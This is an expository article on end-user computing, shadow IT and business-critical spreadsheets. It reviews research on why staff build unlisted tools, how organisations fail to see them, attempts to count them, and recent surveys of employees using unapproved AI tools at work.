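# Shadow IT and spreadsheets: the computing tools that organisations do not know they depend on

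## End-user computing, shadow IT and the comparison with dark matter

End-user computing (EUC) is computing that people build or adapt for their own work when software development is not their job. Examples include an accountant writing spreadsheet formulas and an engineer writing a short script to tidy up test results. Spreadsheets are probably its most common form (*The Future of Spreadsheets in the Big Data Era*, 2018) and the one researchers have studied most. Organisations run a good deal of their business on such tools but keep few records of them. In *End User Computing*, Panko and Port (2013) therefore compared EUC to dark matter, because it is enormous in quantity, important and mostly invisible to the people in charge.

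### The spreadsheet as a program

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Each cell holds either a value that a person typed, such as a number or a name, or a formula, which calculates a value from other cells. Suppose a training officer is costing a course. Cell B1 holds the number of people attending, 30, and B2 holds the price of one lunch, £8. In B3 the officer types =B1*B2, and the cell shows 240. The "B1" in this formula is a reference, the address of another cell. B4 holds the room hire, 500, and B5 holds the formula =B3+B4, which comes to 740. If attendance rises to 40, the officer changes only B1. Because B3 refers to B1 and B5 refers to B3, the software recalculates B3 first, giving 320, and then B5, giving 820, without the officer having to specify the order.

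A spreadsheet is a program because it has inputs, instructions, an order of execution and an output. A few lines of Python could do the same job as a simple one. *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) likens spreadsheets to shell scripts, the short files of commands that system administrators write to automate routine work. A programmer looks at the instructions and sees the results elsewhere, whereas a spreadsheet shows the results and normally displays a formula only when somebody selects its cell. In a large workbook, the total on the front page may depend on a chain of cells across several sheets that the reader never opens. If somebody types a number over a formula in the middle, the chain breaks, but the grid looks the same as before.

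People also use spreadsheets for address lists and holiday rotas, so there is no obvious point at which a list becomes software. According to The Conversation's *Spreadsheet errors can have disastrous consequences*, most users start a new spreadsheet by typing numbers or formulas straight in, and see no need to plan or test it. Experts long encouraged this attitude. *Lessons from Mission-Critical Spreadsheets* (Grossman, Mehrotra and Özlük, 2007) cites a 2002 model curriculum for information systems degrees that grouped spreadsheets with e-mail and word processing, and a popular software engineering book that treated them as a way to avoid writing a program.

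Grossman and colleagues thought this was wrong and looked for counterexamples. They asked people in industry to name a spreadsheet whose loss would stop them doing their job or badly hurt the organisation, and collected eighteen. One came from a software company with four employees, whose only product was a set of three linked spreadsheets, totalling 73 megabytes, which it sold for $30,000 with a 150-page training manual. They found their cases through contacts and wanted interesting ones, so the eighteen don't show what the average spreadsheet is like, but they do show that a spreadsheet can be a serious piece of software.

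### Shadow IT and business-managed IT

Shadow IT is software, hardware or services that people use for work without the knowledge or approval of the IT department. Unlike end-user computing, which is defined by who built the tool, shadow IT is defined by who knows about it.

In *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT*, Kopper, Fürstenau and colleagues (2018) use "shadow IT" only for covert systems. They propose "business-managed IT" for technology that a business unit runs openly, either in agreement with the IT department or sharing the work with it, because the existing vocabulary had no word for a tool that was no longer hidden.

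An example of each helps distinguish the terms. For EUC, *The Management of End User Computing* (Rockart and Flannery, 1981) describes an employee who supported the sales and marketing vice-presidents of a large manufacturer, and who wrote and maintained a model that turned the company's plan into sales targets for each region. For shadow IT, Kopper and colleagues describe engineers at a German company who started building their own order management system in the early 2000s and ran it on their own server, out of the IT department's sight. Their example of business-managed IT is a small pricing system that traders at a bank developed with an outside supplier. The traders followed procedures agreed with the IT department, and tested and launched the system with IT staff.

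End-user computing and shadow IT overlap but are not the same. Most office workers have Excel because the IT department installed it, so Excel is an approved program. The IT department may still have no record of a workbook made in it, even one used to set prices for half the firm, and an audit for unapproved applications will miss that workbook. Conversely, a ready-made online service that a team buys without telling the IT department is shadow IT, but it is not end-user computing because nobody in the team programmed anything.

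Real cases mix the two. Marketing staff at a German electronics company needed a way to schedule customer meetings at trade fairs. Because the IT department had been short of resources before, they subscribed to an online event-management service themselves, then used spreadsheets to transfer the customer details into the company's official customer database. Some IT managers later learned of the service, but the marketing department's own management did not. Kopper and colleagues therefore treat visibility as a scale. At one end, management does not know that a system exists. Further along, a few managers have heard of it, and further still, everybody takes it for granted although nobody has registered it.

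Some researchers use the term "feral" system, which *What Drives the End User to Build a Feral Information System?* (2012) defines as any tool, such as a spreadsheet, that staff use in place of the system the organisation told them to use. This definition largely overlaps with the other terms, but it leaves out tools built where no official system exists.

### From time-sharing to dark matter

The debate about end-user computing is older than the desktop computer. Turner (1985), in *Individual, Organizational, and Societal Implications of End-User Computing*, traced the practice to the 1960s, when time-sharing first let many people use one central computer at once, each from a terminal. By the 1980s many companies ran "information centres", units that trained and helped staff who did their own computing.

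Rockart and Flannery, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied end-user computing in seven companies and reported first on one, which they called APEX. Its staff worked mainly in APL, a terse programming language that allowed quick results. Over five years, APEX's total data-processing budget had grown by 10 percent a year, while use of the time-sharing system had grown by almost 25 percent a year. End-user computing had grown from nothing in the early 1970s to a quarter of the operating budget, with more than 3,000 users.

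About thirty interviews at APEX showed that most users wrote no programs and ran what colleagues had built, a pattern familiar from later writing on spreadsheets. These colleagues were financial analysts or market researchers by title, but several estimated that they spent over 80 percent of their time coding. They did not think of themselves as programmers, so most did not consider documentation part of their job. APEX had documentation standards for APL programs, but managers said these applied only to systems critical to the business. Users decided which systems were critical, and they rarely included their own. The model that produced the regional sales targets was not adequately documented, although salesmen's bonuses depended on its figures.

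Rockart and Flannery wanted companies to manage end-user computing before it alarmed them. They recalled that top managers in the 1970s had reacted to runaway computing projects by cancelling many of them, including useful ones, and they expected end users' projects to be treated the same way. They asked for a policy on which tools to offer, proper support for the people using them, and controls on the important systems.

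The personal computer made the question easier to overlook. VisiCalc, the first computerised spreadsheet, appeared in 1979, and soon a department could buy both the machine and the software out of its own budget. Turner, reporting a conference panel's conclusions, observed that companies were buying PCs piecemeal and tended not to weigh the costs of these purchases against the benefits. *The support and management of user computing in the 1990s* (2003), a survey of 156 organisations, found that many of them were shifting the burden of supporting users to IT departments, outside firms and the users themselves.

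By the 2000s the people still raising the issue were largely specialists in spreadsheet risk, and they had begun to describe it as something large and hidden. Cleary, Ball and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating the use of Software Agents to Reduce The Risk*, wrote of "an overlooked iceberg of problems in end-user computing". In January 2012 the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, an annual academic meeting, held a session on end-user computing (EUC). Panko (2012), in *Introduction to End User Computing*, said that the session's question was what researchers would do if they took EUC seriously. Panko and Port (2012), in *End User Computing*, presented the comparison with dark matter there, and a fuller journal version followed in 2013.

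### What Panko and Port claim

The claim has several parts, which need different kinds of evidence. One part is that EUC is "enormous in quantity and importance", but Panko and Port give no figure for this in their summary of the argument.

Another of their claims is that three groups fail to see it: corporate IT departments, information systems researchers and corporate management. The claim about researchers has a little independent support. Grossman and colleagues searched a leading information systems journal for the word "spreadsheet" in October 2006 and found three papers, only one of them a research paper. That is one keyword in one journal, but the number is strikingly low for the most widespread programming tool in business. On IT departments, Cleary and colleagues observe that IT auditors concentrate on mainstream systems and regard spreadsheets as the users' own problem. On management,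 *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments* (2011) argues that organisations are rarely aware of how far they depend on spreadsheets. That judgement comes from developers of a tool for scanning spreadsheet collections, who had some interest in the answer. For IT departments and management, then, the claim rests here on the experience of people who work with spreadsheets, and nobody in these papers measured what managers knew.

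Panko and Port also call these applications "dark" because organisations overlook their risks. They list errors, privacy violations, leaks of trade secrets, and breaches of compliance rules. Errors are the best studied of these, and Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, put the usual rate at one to five percent of cells. Even a workbook without errors can expose customers' personal details to someone who should not have them, and a departing employee can take it to a competitor.

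Panko and Port also use the term "dark energy", the physicists' name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe, to describe the useful work that EUC does in decision making, science and engineering, and day-to-day operations. The German engineers' order system, for example, grew to several hundred users, and an IT manager at the company who had no part in starting it said that sales and engineering would be much more complicated without it. A firm that simply banned such tools would lose these benefits too.

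Thorne (2018) suggested in *The Role of Spreadsheets in Clinical Decision Support* that clinical decision tools, which turn a patient's details into a score, dose or recommendation, may become the dark matter of clinical computing. Thorne and Collins repeated the original claim in 2026.

### Where the comparison is loose

Dark matter does not reflect, absorb or emit light, so astronomers detect it through its gravity, for instance by measuring how galaxy clusters bend passing light. According to Astronomy's *What's the difference between dark matter and dark energy?*, it makes up about 27 percent of the universe's mass and energy, dark energy about 68 percent, and ordinary matter the remaining 5. Taken literally, the comparison would imply that official IT systems are a small part of all corporate computing. Panko and Port may well believe something similar, but the physics is not evidence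 for it.

The comparison with dark matter works best for how each is detected. Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravitational pull, and organisations often discover an important spreadsheet by its effects, when a payment or a report goes wrong and somebody traces the fault back to it. Thorne and Collins found in their collection of public failures that organisations often did not treat a spreadsheet as an operational system until it had failed.

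Spreadsheets are easier to find than dark matter. Physicists have hunted dark matter particles for decades, and Conover (2026) reports in *Have scientists glimpsed the first dark matter particle?* that the LZ experiment may now have spotted one, though more data are needed to check. A spreadsheet is a file on a disk, often one that the IT department owns and backs up. *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments* used software to scan more than 65,000 of them. Unlike dark matter, a spreadsheet is also visible to some people, such as the clerk who opens it every morning, which suggests that asking people would help to find it.

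The comparison with physics is also inexact. In physics, dark matter and dark energy are separate phenomena, since dark matter pulls things together and dark energy drives them apart. Panko and Port apply both names to the same spreadsheets, using one for their risks and the other for their usefulness.

A scan can list every workbook on a server, with its size and the date of the last change, but nothing in the file records that forty people's bonuses depend on cell F12. The comparison with dark matter therefore still partly holds, because an organisation can know that a tool exists without knowing what depends on it. At the engineering company, the IT department was by then supplying servers for the home-grown order system and connecting it to the official one. Even so, an IT manager told the researchers that "we do not really know for which processes and to what extent" people used it.

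## Why staff build their own tools and why management does not see them

Organisations usually come to depend on an unlisted spreadsheet without deciding to. Someone builds it to get an answer that the official system does not give, and other people start to rely on it over the next few years, with no single step big enough to need approval.

### The life of an unlisted tool

One company that Grossman and colleagues studied sold web-based communications services and had grown faster than its IT systems. Its executives wanted to know which marketing campaigns brought in customers, but the data was in separate databases for sales, marketing, orders and billing, and staff had to chase reports from each. A marketing operations manager eventually built a workbook that took live data from these databases and calculated the return on each campaign.

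In one case in the study, staff built their own tool because the IT department did not know the business and would have needed a much more detailed specification than anyone had at the start. A hotel and a software company found the IT department's internal charges too high, and an electricity supplier that had to price about twenty proposed contracts a day could not wait for the department. Three of the smaller organisations had no IT department. In several others, the department looked after machines, networks and purchased software and did not consider spreadsheets its job. According to The Register (2012), traders manage their own Excel tools because markets move too fast for them to wait for somebody else to make every small change to a formula.

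Building the tool is usually quick. Eckerson and Sherman estimate in *Strategies for Managing Spreadmarts* that a capable analyst can build a prototype within a day or two, while the IT department might take weeks or months. A software professional told Grossman and colleagues that writing the spreadsheet took less time than writing the requirements document for a conventional program. People built fifteen of the eighteen spreadsheets in that study informally, with little or no planning and no clear idea of the end result. This is reasonable for a private calculation.

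Tools that staff build for themselves can spread to colleagues. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) profiles 27 shadow systems, based on 35 interviews. Its appendix describes a file service that skilled users in one business unit wrote and secretly ran in one of their firm's data centres. Other staff heard about it by word of mouth. Another system began as one unit's workaround for a room-booking problem, and many units now use it.

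After that, people arrange their work around the tool. At the hotel, the head of planning had built a spreadsheet to forecast bookings. Housekeeping managers came to use it to plan the next month's staffing, and the finance department used it to predict the next quarter's profit. Such tools last a long time. *Spreadsheet Hell* (Murphy, 2008) draws on the experience of several developers who worked with large corporations, and lists four typical spreadsheet projects. They took between three and twelve months to build and had so far been in use for between fourteen months and nine years.

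Fürstenau, Sandner and Anapliotis studied the problems that arise over the life of shadow systems and found that smaller systems are more likely to disappear, often when several problems occur at once. The unlisted tools that survive are therefore probably larger and more important than the average tool that staff build.

Finally, the author leaves and the spreadsheet passes to the next holder of the job. Grossman and colleagues call such a personal spreadsheet an "accidental legacy system", and three of their eighteen spreadsheets were examples. At a large software company with hundreds of millions in foreign revenue, the assistant treasurer used one every month to plan currency hedges, which are contracts that fix an exchange rate in advance. Two post-holders earlier, somebody had adapted it for the new euro and made a mistake that produced wrong values only some of the time. The assistant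 treasurer found the mistake by checking the cells one by one, and estimated the loss at about $3 million.

Staff can also inherit tools that they can run but cannot explain. *Shadow IT Rationalization in Banking* (D'ottavio, 2026), a master's thesis based on six months of consulting at a major Italian bank, describes Excel macros (stored sequences of commands) and small databases in which undocumented business rules had built up over decades. Staff still applied rules whose purpose nobody remembered. Such a tool is hard to retire because nobody knows which of its rules still matter.

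### What 107 publications found

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, looked beyond single cases. They searched for journal articles and conference papers published between January 2000 and August 2018, kept 107, and recorded which causes, outcomes and remedies each one raised. The most common causes were these:

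| Cause | Share of the 107 publications |
|---|---|
| IT department and business units out of step | 41% |
| Shortcomings of the official systems | 41% |
| Staff ambition and the example of colleagues | 30% |
| Slow IT department | 21% |
| Technology that is easier to obtain and use | 21% |
| Expected savings | 19% |
| Staff with better computing skills | 17% |
| Few or no restrictions | 12% |
| Uncertain business conditions | 10% |

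These percentages measure how often researchers wrote about each cause, not how often it operates, so a cause that many people find interesting will rank highly. Most of the research was also small in scale, with 45 case or interview studies and 22 publications without data. However, the causes at the top of the list match what Grossman and colleagues heard in their interviews.

Among the outcomes, publications mentioned productivity gains as often as security and privacy risks (33 percent each). Fewer mentioned poor integration and inconsistent data (28 percent), duplicated effort (26 percent) or innovation (25 percent). Fifteen percent warned of depending on the one or few people who built a system.

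For governance, Klotz and colleagues separate shadow IT from business-managed IT by whether it is covert. An IT department cannot assess, support or shut down a particular tool that it does not know about. It can only set policies, train staff, monitor the network and improve the official systems. Once it learns of a tool, it can judge the tool's importance and decide who should run it. Klotz and colleagues therefore count any shadow system as business-managed IT as soon as it is discovered. This seems premature, because their own definition also requires the business unit to act in agreement with the IT department, which may find a workbook in an audit without agreeing to its use.

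Although 41 percent of the publications blame shortcomings in the official systems, only 5 percent discuss fixing them as a remedy. Fixing them may not be enough. Klotz and colleagues cite work by Haag and colleagues, who found that users and non-users of shadow systems rated the official system equally useful. If that holds generally, habit, convenience and the example of colleagues must account for some use of shadow systems.

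### Two cycles at a savings bank

In *Shadow Systems, Risk, and Shifting Power Relations in Organizations*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2017) used a case study of a mid-sized savings bank to try to work out how the causes of shadow systems affect one another over time. They described two feedback cycles.

In one cycle, the business units, which have changing needs and a distant relationship with central IT, repeatedly run short of time and money. Each time, they turn to their own shadow systems, which moves some power from central IT to the units. In *Shadow IT, Risk, and Shifting Power Relations in Organizations*, an earlier version of the study, Fürstenau, Sandner and colleagues (2016) add that central IT knew too little about the business.

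In the other cycle, someone comes to see the shadow systems as a risk, and the bank takes back control by closing them or bringing them under central IT. The trigger is the perception of risk, which need not match the harm the tools have done. Calling a spreadsheet risky is also an argument about who should control it, so the researchers treat "risk" as something that shifts power.

A formal risk-management programme belongs to this second cycle. It reduces the number of shadow systems, but the study suggests it may not stop new ones if the original causes remain. Suppose the bank withdraws a spreadsheet that its traders use to price a new product. The traders still need prices, while central IT knows no more about trading than before and now has another tool to maintain. When the product changes, the traders face the same delay, so they build another spreadsheet and have a reason to tell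 fewer people about it.

At an Italian bank, D'ottavio found that unofficial tools carried out checks that the rigid older systems lacked, so removing the tools would also have removed the checks. One bank cannot show how common this pattern is, but there is some support in a survey reported by Eckerson and Sherman. They found that new policies on the proper use of spreadsheets were very effective in only 12 percent of cases, and attributed this to staff who knew how to use spreadsheets properly but thought they had no alternative.

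### Private copies of company data

Eckerson and Sherman wrote about one kind of unlisted tool, the spreadmart. Many companies keep a data warehouse, a central store from which everyone is supposed to take the figures for their reports, and smaller "data marts" for single departments. A spreadmart is a spreadsheet or desktop database that one person or group uses privately for the same purpose. Each month, for instance, an analyst might copy the previous month's sales into a workbook, correct them, add missing figures, and send the result to colleagues. In about half of spreadmarts, people type or import the data by hand, so a later correction in the central store will not reach the copy unless somebody repeats the work.

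Two private copies of the same data soon disagree. The marketing department may count a sale when the customer orders, and the finance department when the company sends the invoice, so an order placed in December and invoiced in January falls into different years. Each department's figure is right by its own definition. Murray Trim, a management accountant at the New Zealand grocery company Foodstuffs South Island, told Eckerson and Sherman about two people who presented different figures for supposedly the same data at a board meeting, each from a different spreadmart.

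Copies also multiply within a single team. Murphy describes a common habit of copying the whole set of workbooks into a new folder each month, so that by December there are twelve copies of January's results. Anyone can change an old month's figures in a new copy. At one of Murphy's clients, the February figures differed widely between the February, March and April reports.

### Why a spreadsheet leaves so little trace

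A department that wants specialist software has to find a product, get approval for the purchase, pay for licences, often every year, and have the program installed. Grossman and colleagues list these steps among the reasons people prefer spreadsheets. At each step, a manager, a purchasing clerk or an IT technician can learn that the tool exists. A new workbook requires none of these steps, because Excel is already on the computer.

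The main cost of these tools is the time of the staff who build them, which appears in the accounts as ordinary salary. Eckerson and Sherman estimate that business analysts spend two days a week on spreadmarts, which costs organisations $780,000 a year. Companies that sold alternatives to spreadmarts sponsored their report, so the figure may be too high. But even a much smaller sum would be enough for a large software project, and no budget has a line for it.

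An IT department tends to discover the programs staff have installed when it upgrades everyone's computers. *Leaving the Shadow* describes a set of tools for monitoring customers' computers that was discovered this way during a move to Windows 7. A workbook that the organisation depends on normally goes unnoticed in an upgrade, because in a list of files it looks just like everyone's letters and holiday rotas.

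Managers often do see what a spreadsheet produces. One of the accidental legacy systems that Grossman and colleagues found belonged to an industrial company with $50 billion of capital invested around the world. Its fourteen top executives, including the chairman of the board, relied on the results when they decided on new investments. They saw the results as a report, so they had little reason to ask who had tested the program behind it. Grossman and colleagues judged that fourteen of the eighteen spreadsheets they studied had received too little planning and checking, and saw no evidence that managers had taken an interest in this. Murphy adds that in many organisations nobody is responsible for spreadsheets, because the job falls between the IT department and the users.

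### Reasons to keep quiet

Some owners guard their tools. At one company in Murphy's collection, the monthly management reports for 120 business units depended on a macro a member of the accounts team had pieced together. It ran for eight hours overnight and failed most months, and each failure delayed all financial reporting by at least a day. The owner still did not welcome help. One of Murphy's contributors called this "Don't touch my baby" syndrome. Murphy doubts that such people make their work obscure to protect their jobs, since they struggle to understand their own old spreadsheets.

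Fürstenau and Rothe (2014) offer two other explanations in *Shadow IT Systems*. The business unit has already spent its own money on the tool, and the few people who made it are attached to it. Neither wants to hand it over, and reporting a tool can mean losing it. Organisations shut down or replaced 15 of the 27 shadow systems in *Leaving the Shadow* after they came to light. IT staff have hidden tools too. One of the 27 was a planning database that somebody in an IT unit had built without the head of IT's permission.

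Many staff who do not report their tools probably do not know they should. Klotz and colleagues cite research by Dittes and colleagues, who found that 80 percent of employees who broke their organisation's IT standards did not know it. They also cite Silic and Back, who found that four of the nine organisations they asked had no policy covering shadow IT. Someone who builds a workbook in an approved program has even less reason to think they should report it.

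Managers can save money by not asking which spreadsheets their organisation depends on. According to Eckerson and Sherman, executives help spreadmarts to spread because they do not want to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a proper reporting system. An executive who asked for a list of important spreadsheets might then have to pay for such a system.

### A useful response or an unmanaged risk

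People who defend these tools point out that the realistic alternative is often no tool at all. Grossman and colleagues say that somebody with a business question can commission a program from the IT department, which may arrive too late to help, or make do with pencil, paper and a calculator. The spreadsheet is a compromise between these. Twelve of the eighteen interviewees chose a spreadsheet even though they knew enough about programming to use something else, so Grossman and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who think that such people are making a mistake. Spreadsheets can also be much cheaper. Murphy reports that a project to produce figures for a regulator cost £30,000 as a spreadsheet, against an estimated £500,000 in a specialised product.

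Critics can use the same example, because the firm could have built the spreadsheet a second time, with proper tests, and still saved most of the money. Murphy says that people rarely build a spreadsheet twice. Organisations that save money by avoiding the IT department do not usually spend it on the checking that the department would have done. The lack of checking matters little while one person uses the tool for one question, but it becomes serious a few years later, when other departments rely on the answer, the author has gone, and probably nobody has reviewed the tool.

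IT managers and business managers also viewed cloud services differently in interviews by Khalil and colleagues, cited by Klotz and colleagues. All ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them. The business managers spoke more about the benefits.

Fürstenau and Rothe wanted to replace this general dispute with a judgement on each tool. They draw a company's applications as a network, with a line between any two that exchange data through an interface. A tool's degree centrality is the number of lines attached to it, divided by the number of other applications. In a company with 21 applications, a spreadsheet that exchanges data with five others scores 5/20, or 0.25. Betweenness centrality reflects how often a tool lies on the shortest route between two other applications, and so how many connections might break without it. They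 regard a tool with high scores as a potential threat to the whole system, and one with low scores as a fairly safe place to try new ideas. When they tried the method at a recycling company, they found several critical shadow systems that the company had disregarded.

The method works only for tools that somebody has already mapped, and it counts only interfaces between applications. If a clerk reads a total from a spreadsheet and types it into the payroll system, the two share no interface, so the spreadsheet could score zero even though everybody's pay depends on it.

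## How many unlisted tools organisations have

Fürstenau and Rothe's network cannot show how many unlisted tools an organisation has. Researchers have tried to count them by asking staff, scanning file servers, and studying collections of files that became public on the web or through a legal investigation. Each method misses some tools, and most counts cover only spreadsheets.

### Asking people

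*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that in 1991 Gable, Yap and Eng examined all 402 non-trivial spreadsheets in one organisation. About 185 of them (46 percent) were rated important or very important to the organisation, and staff used 59 percent of the 402 at least once a month. The total depends on which spreadsheets were judged trivial and left out.

Other surveys that Panko cites asked each person about a single spreadsheet. Chan and Storey asked 256 spreadsheet developers to describe one of theirs, and 42 percent said that the most senior person using its data was the chief executive. Floyd, Walls and Marr asked 72 developers in four firms to choose one model, and the chosen models averaged 6,000 cells. These surveys show that senior managers rely on spreadsheets, but people with a free choice probably pick one they are proud of, so the results don't show what share of all spreadsheets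 is important.

*The Importance and Criticality of Spreadsheets in the City of London* (Croll, 2007) describes half-hour telephone interviews from 2005 with about twenty auditors, bankers, actuaries, regulators and others in London's financial district. One regulator supplied a scale for how much harm an error in a spreadsheet could cause. An error in a "critical" spreadsheet could compromise a financial market or a government and break the law. An error in a "key" one could misstate a firm's profits or tax, and an error in an "important" one could damage its user's career without much effect on the business.

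The City had about 317,000 financial jobs, and Croll estimated that up to 30 percent of them, or 95,000, involved spreadsheets in one of these three classes. The estimate includes people whose mistakes would mainly hurt themselves, and Croll shows no calculation behind the 30 percent, so it is best read as an informed guess. Croll also reported that professional services firms independently checked no more than 1,000 key and critical spreadsheets a year, and that there was "endemic denial" at the highest level about how much the markets used spreadsheets. The report of denial fits Panko and Port's claim that management overlooks these tools, but it is one interviewer's impression, and Croll belonged to a group that campaigns on spreadsheet risk.

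### Scanning file servers

Software can count files that staff have forgotten. *Luminous*, the tool used in *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments*, opens each Excel file in a chosen set of folders and records its size, its contents, who last saved it and which other files it takes data from. Its developers ran it on the shared folders of two finance departments. It found 12,378 spreadsheets at a public-sector company with about ten finance staff, and 57,446 at a food wholesaler with up to twenty.

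This is more than a thousand files for each member of the finance staff, but the ratio is misleading. At the wholesaler, 66 different people had saved files in these folders since January 2010, and some files dated from 1997. Staff also made a new copy of many workbooks each month, week or even day, so one regular task could produce hundreds of files.

The dates give a rough idea of how many files were still in use. In each month from January 2010 to March 2011, between 600 and 1,000 of the wholesaler's files were changed for the last time. That makes 9,000 to 15,000 files over the fifteen months, so roughly three-quarters or more of the collection had not changed since 2009. Many of those were probably abandoned, but some may still have been in use, because people can consult a price table every day without editing it.

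The scan did not cover people's own computers. The developers found that many workbooks on the servers took data from files on individual PCs, so the scan missed some spreadsheets that supplied data to those it counted. It also could not open 3,263 password-protected files at the wholesaler, and people may be more likely to put passwords on spreadsheets that matter.

How much a server scan misses depends on where people keep their files. *Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting* (Mkamanga and Thorne, 2021) surveyed a water utility in Malawi with more than 500 employees and received 71 replies to 80 questionnaires. Sixty-one percent kept their spreadsheets on their own computer and another 24 percent on flash drives, because the utility lacked a central file store. A server scan there would have found very little, although more than 70 percent of staff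 thought spreadsheets were critical to their jobs.

Links between files can help identify which spreadsheets matter. At the public-sector company, 26 percent of the files took data from another workbook, and at the wholesaler 17 percent did. One workbook, a daily bank report, supplied data directly or indirectly to more than 250 others, so it would be a reasonable file to examine first.

### Collections that became public

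Companies rarely let researchers study their spreadsheets, partly because the files may contain confidential prices and embarrassing errors. But the emails of Enron, an American energy company, became public during the investigation that followed its bankruptcy. Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014), in *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, extracted every attachment from the mailboxes of 130 employees and found 51,572 Excel files. Removing exact duplicates left 16,189, of which they could analyse 15,770.

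They compared the Enron files with EUSES, a collection of about 4,500 spreadsheets that researchers had gathered mainly with search engines and published in 2005. The medians in the table come from Jansen's *Enron versus EUSES* (2015), which analysed the same two collections.

| | Enron | EUSES |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets analysed | 15,770 | 4,447 |
| Spreadsheets with formulas | 9,120 | 1,961 |
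| Formula cells in total | 20,277,835 | 730,186 |
| Formula cells per spreadsheet with formulas, average | 2,223 | 372 |
| Formula cells per spreadsheet with formulas, median | 128 | 73 |
| Distinct formulas per spreadsheet with formulas, average | 100 | 33 |
| Distinct formulas per spreadsheet with formulas, median | 14 | 10 |

The Enron total of 20 million formula cells overstates how many formulas people wrote, because dragging one formula down a column of 500 rows creates 500 formula cells. Counting each such formula once reduces the Enron average from about 2,200 to 100. A few very large spreadsheets also raise the average, and the largest has 175,568 formula cells. Half of the Enron spreadsheets with formulas have at most 14 distinct formulas, few enough for a colleague to read through.

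Hermans and Murphy-Hill describe the EUSES spreadsheets as substantially smaller than Enron's, while Jansen considers the two sets quite similar. This apparent disagreement arises because the averages differ sixfold, but the medians less than twofold. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, uses the Enron and *Luminous* counts as evidence of "massive numbers of large spreadsheets". The typical spreadsheet is not large, but Panko's claim is reasonable, because more than 2,000 Enron files, a quarter of those with formulas, have at least 758 formula cells.

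The Enron collection contains only files attached to emails, so it omits every spreadsheet that stayed on one person's computer. A workbook also appears twice if someone changed one cell and sent it again. The files date from 2000 and 2001, when Excel was less capable and businesses had fewer alternatives to it.

EUSES represents office work less well, because its files came from the public web and students made many of them for assignments. A later collection called FUSE contains almost 250,000 spreadsheets from a public web archive. Jansen and Hermans (2018), in *The use of Charts, Pivot Tables, and Array Formulas*, still preferred Enron, because its files came from a working business. These collections help researchers describe spreadsheets, but they cannot show how many one organisation has.

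### How many people program without being programmers

Another approach is to estimate how many people build tools. In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted that the United States would have 55 million people doing "end-user programming" by 2005. *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* traced this number to its source and found that it was an estimate of computer users in businesses. The estimate also assumed that the share of staff using computers would stay constant.

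Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) improved the calculation with newer labour statistics. They projected 90 million computer users in American workplaces in 2012, of whom more than 55 million would use spreadsheets or databases and so might program. Boehm's figure for all computer users in 2005 is almost the same as this 55 million, so the two are easy to confuse. Hermans and Murphy-Hill cite Scaffidi and colleagues for "more than 55 million end user programmers", although that figure includes people who only type data into a spreadsheet or read what a colleague has made.

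*End-User Software Engineering and Why It Matters* therefore gives a range. More than 12 million Americans who were not professional programmers said they programmed at work, and more than 50 million used spreadsheets and databases, compared with about 3 million professional programmers. The 12 million figure misses people like the analysts at APEX, who did not see their coding as programming, while the 50 million figure includes anyone who keeps an address list in Excel.

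These estimates are about twenty years old. For professionals, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 4,347,980 American jobs in programming and computing in 2025. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 3 million because it includes managers of computer systems and information security analysts. The 12 million people who said they programmed at work still outnumber this broader group by almost three to one. Neither number can be converted into a count of tools, since one person may have built fifty and another none.

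### Unapproved AI at work

Surveys of shadow AI, AI tools that people use for work without their organisation's approval, are more recent and much larger. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne conducted the study with funding from the consultancy KPMG. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, the workplace results come from the more than 32,000 respondents who had jobs.

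Fifty-eight percent of employees said they intentionally used AI at work regularly, though "regularly" included once every few months. Thirty-one percent used it at least weekly. Among employees who used AI, 44 percent had used it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used it. Excluding people who did these things only rarely, the shares were 31 and 42 percent respectively.

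Since 27 percent of employees never used AI, the 44 percent of AI users who broke policy are about a third of all employees, and the 61 percent who avoided revealing their use are about 45 percent. The true shares may be higher because, although the survey was anonymous, Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may still have under-reported behaviour that reflects badly on them.

Seventy percent of the employees who used AI used free public tools, while 42 percent used tools from their employer, so some used both. About two in five said that their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Practices such as uploading company information to public tools were most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67 percent) and least common where it had no policy (33 percent). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective. But employers may have introduced bans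 because their staff were already doing this, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

Most of the 2026 surveys come from companies with something to sell, and their questions differ. Lenovo, a computer manufacturer, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations in twelve countries in December 2025 and January 2026. More than 70 percent used AI every week, and up to a third did so without oversight from IT, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. PagerDuty, a software company, found that 66 percent of office professionals had worked with AI tools they thought their employer did not permit, as TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) cites a figure from the office equipment maker Ricoh that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.

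The highest figure comes from the broadest question. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees by the careers website Resume Now, 76 percent had used AI tools that they had found for themselves. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* notes that 41 percent said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance, so many of those using such tools may not have broken any rule.

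Survey results also depend on who is asked. Gallup surveyed 23,700 American employees in February 2026, and *AI at Work, Quantified* reports that 13 percent used AI daily and 28 percent a few times a week. Together these groups make up at most 41 percent, far below the 70 percent in Lenovo's survey, which covered only organisations with at least 1,000 staff.

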